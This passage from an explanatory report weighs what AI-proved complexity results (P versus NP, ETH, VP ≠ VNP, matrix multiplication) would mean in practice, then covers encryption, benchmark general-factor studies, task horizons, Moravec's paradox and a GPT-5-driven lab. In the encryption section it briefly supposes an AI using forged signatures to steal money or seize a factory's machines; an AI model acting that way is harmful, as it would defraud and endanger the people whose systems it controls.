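A proof that P ≠ NP would give engineers no new algorithm, and it would not prove that encryption is secure. It would mean that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem, whereas secure encryption requires almost every randomly chosen key to be hard to find. No one has shown that factoring large numbers, the problem behind the widely used RSA encryption system, is NP-hard, so a fast way to factor could exist even if P ≠ NP.

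The ideas in a proof that P ≠ NP might be more useful than the theorem itself. Fortnow points out that such a proof would have to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that nobody really knows why neural networks are so powerful. People might learn from the proof how to design better algorithms, but they would have to understand it first, and that has been slow with the other AI proofs of 2026.

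### If P = NP

A proof that P = NP could show that polynomial-time algorithms for NP problems exist without providing one. It would still show that an algorithm Leonid Levin described in 1973 finds solutions to these problems in polynomial time. Levin's algorithm runs all possible programs side by side, gives most of its time to the shortest ones, and checks everything they output. If some program can quickly find a short enough route for a driver, Levin's algorithm will find one too. It will take longer by a fixed factor, but that factor is enormous. A program 1,000 bits long, about the length of one or two lines of text, gets roughly one part in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of the running time, so Levin's algorithm takes about 10³⁰¹ times as long as the program would on its own.

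An explicit algorithm might be no more useful. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps for n yes-or-no inputs would need 10²⁰⁰ steps for 100 inputs, while trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations by brute force would take only about 10³⁰. The polynomial algorithm becomes faster than brute force only beyond about 996 inputs, where both take around 10³⁰⁰ steps.

Slow polynomial methods often improve. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first method proven to test whether a number is prime in polynomial time and without error. Its running time grew with roughly the 12th power of the number of digits, and within a few years other mathematicians reduced that to the sixth. But most software still uses an older test that is much faster and has a tiny chance of being wrong.

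### What a practical algorithm could do

An algorithm that solved NP-hard problems in, say, n² steps would be one of the most useful tools ever invented, because it would work on any problem where a computer can quickly check a proposed answer. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) lists medicine, airline operations, shipping and the design of AI systems among the areas it could transform. An airline could find the cheapest way to assign crews to flights every morning, and a chip maker could find the layout with the shortest wiring.

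A fast method for NP problems would also solve some problems that look even harder. One example is designing a bridge that has to withstand every combination of loads on a long list. Checking a design means searching for a combination that would break it, which is an NP problem, so the method could do it quickly. Because the check would be quick, finding a design that passes would also be an NP problem, and the same method would solve it.

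The algorithm could also do mathematics. 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese report on the autumn's results, recounts a 1956 letter from the logician Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann. Gödel observed that a machine able to find a proof of length n in n or n² steps could entirely take over mathematicians' work on yes-or-no questions. At n² steps, a formal proof a million symbols long would take 10¹² steps to find, or about 17 minutes on a computer that does a billion steps a second.

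Fortnow would like P to equal NP, because a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would "optimize everything" and help cure diseases without the risk of AI systems rising up against people. Gasarch replied in the comments that encryption would fail first, and he doubts that civilisation would get through that period in good shape.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In autumn 2026, AI systems produced several results about the limits of algorithms that give some idea of how much a solution to P versus NP might change in practice. One concerns 3-SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether any assignment of values to yes-or-no variables meets every condition in a list. Each condition has a form like "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Trying every assignment of n variables takes 2ⁿ attempts, but older algorithms need only about 1.31ⁿ steps. For 100 variables, that is roughly half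 a trillion steps instead of 10³⁰.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that there is a limit to such improvements. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in at most a fixed multiple of 2^(εn) steps. Roughly, this means that the worst-case work keeps doubling each time the problem grows by a certain number of variables, whatever the algorithm.

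On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an algorithm that would refute ETH. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the number of steps as 2^(c × n × log log n / √(log n)), where c is a constant. For brute force, the exponent is just n. The fraction that multiplies n eventually drops below any fixed positive number, so ETH would be false, but the fraction drops extremely slowly. The table uses logarithms to base 2.

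| Number of variables, n | log log n / √(log n) |
|---|---|
| About a million (2²⁰) | 0.97 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 0.66 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.32 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.13 |

The constant in front of the fraction means the benefit starts only at even larger problem sizes. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) cites a remark in Anthropic's paper that its algorithm beats trying every assignment only if log m is greater than 8,000, where m is the number of conditions. If the logarithm is base 2, the problem must have more than 10²⁴⁰⁸ conditions, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

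The best older algorithms are harder to beat than brute force. Majdoddin estimates that Anthropic's algorithm would overtake them at 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions in a simple case with one condition per variable, and reduces this to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶, by refining the method. For 3-SAT in general, even the refined version needs 2 to the power of 8.6 billion variables to overtake them. Majdoddin also argues that no algorithm of the same broad type could beat them on general 3-SAT with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables. OpenAI's main algorithm amounts to brute force until the number of variables reaches 2 to the power of 10.9 billion. Majdoddin wrote the preprint with Claude models and calls the figures lower bounds, but two other researchers independently reached some of the same figures. Even if the figures are wrong by a huge factor, neither algorithm has any practical use.

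Computer scientists are still checking the refutations. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, OpenAI's Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than its paper claims, but that bound would still refute ETH. Impagliazzo and Paturi are helping to organise an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who has long doubted the hypothesis. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Williams hopes the result will lead to much more efficient ways of computing, while Impagliazzo expects "no immediate consequences for almost all people". In November, Brunner and colleagues treated ETH as refuted, while *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) still described the refutations as claims.

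Hundreds of theorems have the form "if ETH is true, no algorithm can solve problem X in fewer than Y steps". Brunner and colleagues show that many of them still hold almost unchanged under a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict. For example, when the driver's addresses are points on a plane, ETH implied that finding the shortest tour takes about 2^(√n) steps in the worst case. The weaker hypothesis still rules out an algorithm that takes only 2^(n^0.49) steps, or one with any other fixed power of n below one half in the exponent. With 0.49, the exponent for 10,000 addresses falls from 100 to about 91, ignoring constants.

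Some problems don't seem to benefit even in theory. Suppose an engineer has to pick relay stations that form a single connected network. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* explains that a natural way to express "connected" as a satisfiability problem uses about n log n variables for n stations. With 1,000 stations, that is about 10,000 variables. A modest saving on 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ doesn't help, because trying every set of stations takes only 2¹⁰⁰⁰ attempts.

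### VP, VNP and matrix multiplication

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI published proofs, less than four hours apart, that VP ≠ VNP. Leslie Valiant posed this algebraic counterpart of P versus NP in 1979. The problem concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13-by-13 grid, both have more than six billion terms, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A known shortcut reduces the determinant to fewer than 1,000 multiplications and divisions. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any polynomial as the grid gets larger.

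Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an n-by-n grid takes at least exp(c × (log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a constant, and OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*). Anthropic's bound grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential, and the best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations. If c is 1, the bound exceeds n³ only for grids with more than 500 billion rows, so the proofs tell us almost nothing about grids of practical size. Even a stronger bound would have had no practical effect, because nobody was calculating large permanents quickly.

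Both proofs come with Lean code, about 73,000 lines from Anthropic and 440,000 from OpenAI. A second, independently written program also accepted Anthropic's proof. But NDTV quotes the company's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof". Someone also still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the one in the paper. Aaronson considers the Lean certificates stronger evidence than journals normally ask for. He also regards the result as a warm-up for P ≠ NP, although neither proof settles that question.

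The next day OpenAI claimed an exact answer to another old question, how fast anyone can multiply two n-by-n matrices, or grids of numbers. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the computation in running AI models and in many engineering simulations, so a faster method could be useful in practice. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, and Volker Strassen's method from the late 1960s takes about n^2.81. OpenAI's October release included a method that takes about n^(9/4), and in the new paper OpenAI argues that no method can have a lower exponent. For n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, the three methods take 10¹², about 1.7 × 10¹¹ and 10⁹ steps respectively.

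A thousandfold saving would be worth billions of dollars to AI companies, but whether they can get it depends on the constant factors in the running time. If the new method takes a million times n^(9/4) steps, it beats the schoolbook method only when n exceeds 100 million, and one matrix of that size would fill about 80,000 one-terabyte disks. Large constants are also why earlier methods with exponents near 2.37 never became practical. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) treats the 9/4 result as a claim but is inclined to believe it, because his working assumption is that proofs directly from OpenAI or Anthropic are correct unless he hears otherwise. That assumption is based on the companies' record, so this proof still needs to be checked.

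The most thoroughly checked result of that week may have had the least practical effect. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster algorithm for finding the network of lowest total weight that connects a set of points. They credit the main ideas to an OpenAI model, but verified and simplified the argument themselves. The older algorithm's running time was already proportional to the size of the input, times a factor of at most four for any input that could exist in practice.

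### Encryption

Encryption is an exception because breaking it may require only mathematics. With a fast enough algorithm, an attacker can read an intercepted message on an ordinary computer, without new materials or a factory.

Finding an encryption key is an NP problem, since a computer can quickly check whether a guessed key turns the encrypted message into sensible text. A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, too many to try, but a practical algorithm for NP problems would find the right one. The main exception is a random key as long as the message and used only once. The encrypted text could then decrypt to any message of that length, so no algorithm could tell which message was real.

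The attacker could also forge the digital signatures that computers use to decide which payments and software updates to accept. An AI with this ability could steal money and designs, or take control of a factory's machines. That would help it get things built, but only things that somebody already knows how to make or that the AI could work out how to make.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a new attack on simplified versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected any system in use.

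On 30 November the company released four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Two new US encryption standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattice problems that researchers thought even quantum computers could not solve quickly. An unreleased Claude model found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems faster than earlier algorithms, but only at sizes far beyond those in use. It is "dramatically slower" than existing methods at real key sizes, according to a company statement in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

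Outside cryptographers had received drafts two weeks earlier and agreed. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers estimated that breaking today's encryption this way would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT said in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that the attack would matter only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. The result still surprised experts, and the review group thinks it is reasonable to expect improvements. Anthropic is now slightly less confident in the two standards over the long run, but more confident in a slower alternative that uses less structured lattices.

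The rumours before the release were far more alarming. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he was "virtually certain", based on several reliable sources, that AI companies were withholding at least one major cryptographic finding, though he was much less sure what it was. The Guardian then reported that the companies had findings that could upend the security of the whole internet, according to Otto. On 27 November, Aaronson correctly predicted that the coming breakthrough would not endanger systems in use, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) recounts. Outsiders can't tell whether the companies are holding anything else back. Basu and Sabin note that no AI has publicly shown that it can break widely used modern encryption.

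Even in cryptography, mathematics is enough only if the algorithm runs on a computer that people already have. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that breaks RSA, but 32 years later nobody has built a quantum computer large enough to use it on real keys. Better mathematics can reduce the size of the machine needed, but somebody still has to build it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of 23 November that used AI to make a quantum attack on RSA more efficient.

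Defenders also face physical delays. Some organisations would have to replace equipment to change their encryption, and many don't know which methods they use. US government agencies have until the end of 2030 to move their most important systems to new methods of exchanging keys, and until 2035 to move the rest, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A practical proof that P = NP could therefore do a lot of damage before anyone could respond.

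### Why a perfect solver is not an engineer

A practical algorithm for NP problems would work only on questions that somebody had stated precisely. Designing a longer-lasting battery, for example, would first require a model that predicts how long a cell with a given recipe will last. The algorithm could then find the recipe with the longest predicted life among more candidates than anyone could list, but it could not check whether the prediction was right.

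A more powerful search can widen the gap between a battery cell's predicted and actual life. Suppose every recipe lasts 1,000 cycles, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 100 cycles. The best of a thousand predictions will be about 1,320 cycles, and the best of a billion about 1,600. Either way, the engineers get a cell that lasts 1,000. Real models contain information about which recipes are better, so a real search would usually find an improvement. But as the number of candidates grows, the model is more likely to be badly wrong about the winner.

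The algorithm could also help find a better model. A computer can quickly check whether a short, fast program reproduces a set of measurements, so finding the shortest such program is also an NP problem. Anyone with a practical algorithm would therefore have something close to the ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's story, who works out the laws of physics from very little data. Such an algorithm could help choose the next experiment by finding one for which the remaining models' predictions differ as much as possible.

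A fast method for NP problems would be an enormous help to science and could greatly reduce the number of experiments, but it would not remove the need for them. If nobody has tested a coating for longer than a year, two models can fit every measurement and still predict different wear in the second year. Somebody would have to run the longer test or find another measurement that distinguishes the models. The method may not help at all if a model takes years to run, as accurate simulations of matter sometimes do, because its predictions can't be checked quickly.

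An engineer also has to work out what to ask for, often from failed prototypes, and the algorithm would not do that.

### Whether NP-hardness limits a superintelligence

If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence could not efficiently solve every instance of an NP-hard design problem. It might still be able to build advanced technology, because engineers seldom have to solve the worst cases.

Programs called SAT solvers routinely solve satisfiability problems with millions of variables, for example to check that a computer chip will work as designed. A solver guesses the value of one variable, works out what follows, and continues until it finds a solution or a contradiction. After a contradiction, it identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. In a chip design, a few variables determine most of the others, so each added condition can rule out a vast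 number of assignments. Fortnow accepts that even if P ≠ NP, solvers and neural networks could work well on the problems people care about.

The same solvers can fail on random 3-SAT problems with only several hundred variables. The hardest of these have about 4.27 conditions per variable. Problems with far fewer conditions have many solutions, and solvers find contradictions sooner in problems with far more. A problem's difficulty thus depends much more on its structure than on its size, and designs that people want to build usually have a lot of structure.

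Engineers can also accept a nearly optimal answer. Helsgaun's tour of 24,978 places in Sweden measured 855,597 units on the researchers' map. Eurasia Review recounts that within three months of his finding it, the researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. A better route could therefore save at most 0.008%, or about 80 metres on a 1,000-kilometre trip, so a delivery company would have had no reason to wait for one. Closing that gap took another 11 months and did not change the route.

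P ≠ NP would limit human engineers as much as it would limit an AI, and they have still built aircraft and computers. So it wouldn't rule out an AI doing far better than they have.

Some problems would remain hard, however clever the AI. For the problem of finding the largest group of mutual friends in a network, even finding a group one hundredth as large as the biggest is NP-hard. Cryptographers look for problems whose typical instances are hard, and choose their keys at random so that attackers don't get easy ones. If they have succeeded, a superintelligence could not break the encryption by calculation alone, although it might steal the key. But an engineer who finds a design too hard to analyse can choose a different one.

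## Whether measured AI abilities rise together

If settling P versus NP would give engineers little they could use, it matters to a forecaster mainly as a sign of what else the AI can do. One way to judge how reliable that sign would be is to check whether existing AI systems that do well at mathematics also do well at other things. Researchers have borrowed a method for this from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single "general intelligence" was responsible.

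### How to extract a general factor

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across different tests. Suppose five AI systems take three tests, with these invented results:

| System | Mathematics | Coding | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
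| E | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The correlation between any two of the tests is 0.7, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Suppose someone uses only the last column, each system's average, to predict its three scores. The predictions are exactly right for D and E and off by at most 10 points for the others. Statisticians measure variation by squaring each score's distance from the test's average (50 here) and adding up the results. The total is 3,000 for the 15 real scores and 2,400 for the 15 predictions, so the general factor explains 80% of the variance. The remaining 20% comes from A, B and C, which are equally good overall but have different strengths.

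Real tests don't all correlate equally. In principal component analysis, the usual method, researchers first rescale the scores so that every test has the same average and spread. They then find the weighted sum of the tests that explains the most variance. Factor analysis, a related method, separates what the tests have in common from what is specific to each.

The share explained also depends on the number of tests. If k tests all correlate with each other at r, the first component explains

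(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the variance. Three completely unrelated tests would still give 33%, while 30 unrelated tests would give about 3%. A share of 50% is therefore unimpressive for three tests but substantial for 30.

### How many factors researchers have found

Early studies of language models differed on whether there was one main factor. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also found one dominant dimension.

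More recent work mostly agrees with them. It includes Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by the general factor |
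| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% by the first component, about 97% by the first three |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half by the first component |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% by a single factor |

In people, a general factor typically explains 40% to 50%, according to Ilić and Gignac, so language models look more uniform than humans do.

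Burnell and colleagues' result is less of an exception than it seems, because their three factors correlate with each other (0.51 for comprehension and reasoning) and the statistical fit was rather poor, as they had only 29 models for 27 tasks. But they found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If that training caused both differences, a developer can improve one ability while damaging another.

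Two findings favour the view that one general ability drives performance on all tasks. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the test most closely tied to the general factor was a set of mathematics questions. Ruan and colleagues used simple test scores and data from much weaker models to correctly predict how well GPT-4 would carry out multi-step tasks as an agent. A successful prediction about a stronger model is better evidence than a correlation among models already measured. However, the prediction relied heavily on programming skill, and the agents worked entirely on computers.

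Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening. On a set of four tests, it explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% over the next six months, and 64% after that, when companies began training models to reason at length. The last figure comes from only four models, so it could easily be due to chance.

He also subtracts the general factor from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, averaging −0.24. He reads this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor, but the subtraction itself makes correlations negative. In the invented table, subtracting each system's average from its scores changes the correlation between any two tests from 0.7 to −0.5. With five equally weighted tests, the arithmetic alone would produce an average of about −0.25. Individual pairs of tests are more informative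 than the average. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still correlate at 0.59 after the subtraction, as expected if both depend on the same kind of reasoning, although this result is based on 19 models.

### Why the scores might rise together

Phones released over the past 15 years would also show a strong general factor, since newer ones have better cameras, more memory and faster processors. But a better camera does not add memory. Manufacturers improved all three features because customers wanted them.

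Release dates have a similar effect on AI scores. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks ranked models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Correlations were nearly as high between different kinds of test (0.68) as within one kind (0.79), although Epoch's notes on the analysis reverse the two figures. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering many years will correlate strongly whatever they measure, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost everything.

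Krakauer tried to remove this effect by measuring how far each model scored above or below what was expected for its release date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, so the date explains some of the pattern but probably not most of it. Other shared causes remain. For example, a company with more chips, data and staff than its rivals can improve its models on every test at once, even if each improvement takes separate work.

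Epoch AI distinguishes two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But an AI's proof settling P versus NP would be strong evidence that it could do engineering only in the deep world. In the contingent world, we would also have to know whether the developer had worked on the AI's engineering ability.

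Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent world in its second component, which was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all Claude models, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, since an unreleased Claude did much of the hardest reasoning in the Riemann proof of November 2026. Scores alone can't show whether Anthropic invested in mathematics or its models improved in general.

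The same component contrasted FrontierMath Tier 4 with a test based on Factorio, a video game about building factories. Relative to their general level, models that were unusually good at one tended to be unusually bad at the other. This is one of the few comparisons in the data between very hard mathematics and anything resembling industry, though it is far from a study of engineering.

These results don't show how good an AI is at any particular task, because the analysis discards that information when it rescales the scores. If every coding score in the invented table were divided by ten, the systems would be very bad at coding, but the general factor would still explain exactly 80%. Two abilities can be perfectly correlated and still differ by any amount, as with the two that doubled every year.

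The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) tracks levels of AI ability over time. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single number, estimating each benchmark's difficulty from models that were tested on several of them. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The index measures general performance on these benchmarks, so a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, as Epoch AI notes. An AI that was superb at proofs and mediocre elsewhere could settle P versus NP without reaching a remarkable ECI.

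All these studies also rely on tests that a model can take on a computer, mostly by writing text or code. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that none of their 12 tests measured spatial ability and that this may have inflated the general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its 75% figure as a sign that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing. Epoch's data includes CadEval, a test of computer-aided design. It contributes to the general component about as much as most other benchmarks, which is some evidence that design ability rises with the rest. But no model in these studies had to build what it designed and test whether it worked.

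The missing correlation matters a great deal. Suppose that abilities in mathematics and in making physical things both follow bell curves across AI systems, and that building a certain machine requires physical-making ability at least three standard deviations above average. About one system in 740 would qualify. Among systems four standard deviations above average in mathematics, about 45% would qualify if the two abilities correlated at 0.73, as Epoch's benchmarks typically do, but only about 3% would if they correlated at 0.3.

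### Task horizons in different domains

METR, where Ajeya Cotra works, compares abilities on a scale that does show levels. The scale is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a one-hour horizon may need only a few minutes to complete an hour-long task.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons for several kinds of task from existing benchmarks.

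| Kind of task | Horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 50 to 200 minutes | About 3 months on practice exams |
| Software | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | About 2 minutes | Similar to software |
| Driving, with Tesla's system | Measured differently | About 20 months |

The two-minute figure for operating a computer comes from METR's estimate that time horizons for computer use were about 50 times shorter than the others. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 50-fold in just under two years, so METR describes computer use as about two years behind. More than 75% of the failures that one benchmark's designers examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, often when the AI had the right plan.

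Driving has improved more slowly. Over five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows eightfold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold, so the gap between them keeps widening even though both rise steadily.

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but its figures are rough. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated how long a human would take by doing 28 questions himself, getting 24 right. The driving data comes from surveys and apps that record how far Teslas go before the driver has to take over, and METR thinks Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, is probably far ahead of Tesla. METR also looked up scores for 18 robot tasks but drew no conclusions about robots.

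The choice of domains may matter more than the errors. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always easy to run and score, which also makes it easy to train AI on them. The same property helped AI make early progress in mathematics. The benchmarks include little laboratory work, and little nursing or management, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. A comparison limited to tasks that are easy to test probably understates how unevenly AI abilities develop.

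Since then, software horizons have grown beyond what METR can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In September 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still referred readers to the 2025 comparison for other domains, so there is no equally recent METR figure for computer use or driving. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Even within software, the agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, whose goals are less clearly specified. Engineering projects tend to be messy in this way.

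A robot horizon would be harder to measure, because speed, reliability and cost all matter, and a robot that succeeds in a demonstration may fail in a new setting. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assesses robots task by task on each of these instead of giving them a single score.

### Moravec's paradox

The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. In a 1988 passage quoted in You On AI's *Moravec's Paradox*, he wrote that computers could play checkers at an adult level but lacked the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this gap to evolution, which has refined sensing and movement for much longer than reasoning.

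If Moravec's paradox is a reliable rule, people should expect an AI that can settle P versus NP well before one that can assemble a new machine by hand. But it may not be reliable. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* says that the rule would let us predict which abilities AI will gain next from how hard they are for humans, but that nobody has ever checked it. The famous examples can't test it, because people chose them for being surprising. A fair test must also include tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as adding two small numbers, and tasks that are hard for both.

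Recent robots fit the evolutionary explanation poorly. In August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human, according to Understanding AI (2026). But making a bed and hammering a nail were still on a list of challenges that no robot company had publicly met. Animals ran long before primates had dexterous hands, so running should have been the harder problem if a skill's evolutionary age determined how hard it was for machines.

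Scarcity of training data explains the order better. Simulators can supply the data for running and dancing, as they can for walking, because "the floor doesn't do anything", as one robotics executive told Understanding AI. But a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up, and no simulator models all such objects well. There is also no stock of recorded hand movements comparable in size to the text on the internet. To teach a robot to turn a sock inside out, researchers at the company Physical Intelligence had to collect 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data, by steering the robot themselves.

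The shortage of training data may not last. *The One Nine Thesis*, by Rintamaki, lists other sources, including large simulations, internet videos, recordings from cameras that people wear, and robots already at work. In August 2026 two companies, Generalist and Skild AI, each said that its latest model could learn a new task from a single human demonstration. These are the companies' own claims, and it is unclear how much the new tasks differed from those in training. If the results hold up more widely, they are the kind of progress that Cotra's forecast depends on. But that progress would come from better robot models, and an AI's skill at proofs would be little evidence of whether its developers had built one.

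The harm that errors can do is another obstacle, and it may help explain why driving has improved so slowly. A driver that succeeds only half the time is useless. If a system is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 50% horizon of ten hours means the system can run for only about 52 seconds with 99.9% reliability. An AI's failed proofs do almost no harm because a proof checker rejects them, but nobody can undo a crash, so developers of self-driving cars have to expand gradually.

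Errors matter less when a machine can fail safely, and an AI trying to build a single working prototype needs only one attempt to succeed. It still has to identify which attempt succeeded, and faults in a machine that has to last for years may not appear at first.

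## What AI has done in laboratories and with robots

None of the benchmarks behind those correlations required an AI to make anything. Since 2025, several companies have had AI systems run experiments, or have had laboratories make and test the systems' designs. Most of the strongest results come from biology, where living cells or cell extracts do much of the manufacturing.

### GPT-5 and the Ginkgo laboratory

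In one project, OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the experiments, and robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks carried them out. The project aimed to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. The method also needs DNA and many salts, sugars and other chemicals that affect one another in unpredictable ways.

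Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells. Each plate had room for 78 recipes, and robots mixed each recipe four times. The recipes produced a protein that glows green, so an instrument could measure the yield. GPT-5 then used the results to plan the next round.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
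|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had no results to learn from |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, a computer, a rival group's paper, and better DNA and extract |
| 5 | 62 | Little |
| 6 | 128 | Selection of designs using criteria written by experts |

The best of the 29,527 recipes tried over six months made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

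GPT-5 does not deserve all the credit. The $698 comes from the rival group's published results, not a side-by-side test. The robots also usually put fixed amounts of extract and DNA into each well, smaller than the rival group had used. These two ingredients made up more than 90% of the cost of the rival recipe. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, 40% to 50% of the saving came from the smaller amounts, which GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen. Costs and yields improved sharply in the fourth round, but too many things changed at once to tell which mattered most. When the laboratory tried one of the best recipes on 12 other proteins, a standard test detected only six.

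The reactions usually took 20 hours, so six rounds would have taken five days if the laboratory could have run all the plates in a round at once. Much of the remaining time probably went on work by people, who replaced solutions that the robots dispensed unevenly, bought ingredients, and prepared better DNA and extract. The last three rounds took only two months, after people had dealt with many of these problems. Experiments and materials therefore seem to have determined how fast the work went. A better reasoner might have needed fewer rounds, but it would still have had to wait for supplies. GPT-5 also asked for several enzymes that nobody sold.

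In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, credits the result to robots that worked around the clock and to sharing data across a hundred hypotheses. He doesn't think GPT-5 was smarter than scientists. Kelly sells laboratory automation, so he has a reason to praise the robots, but the number of recipes supports his explanation. OpenAI says that once a laboratory can run thousands of reactions in the time people need for dozens, the cost of the chemicals becomes the limiting factor.

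The fast test, which used plates, also predicted yields in small tubes imperfectly. The record recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in plates, probably because less oxygen reaches the liquid there. That was the lowest plate yield among the six best recipes in the paper. People had to retest a selection of promising recipes in tubes by hand to find the record recipe.

### Proteins and viruses designed by AI

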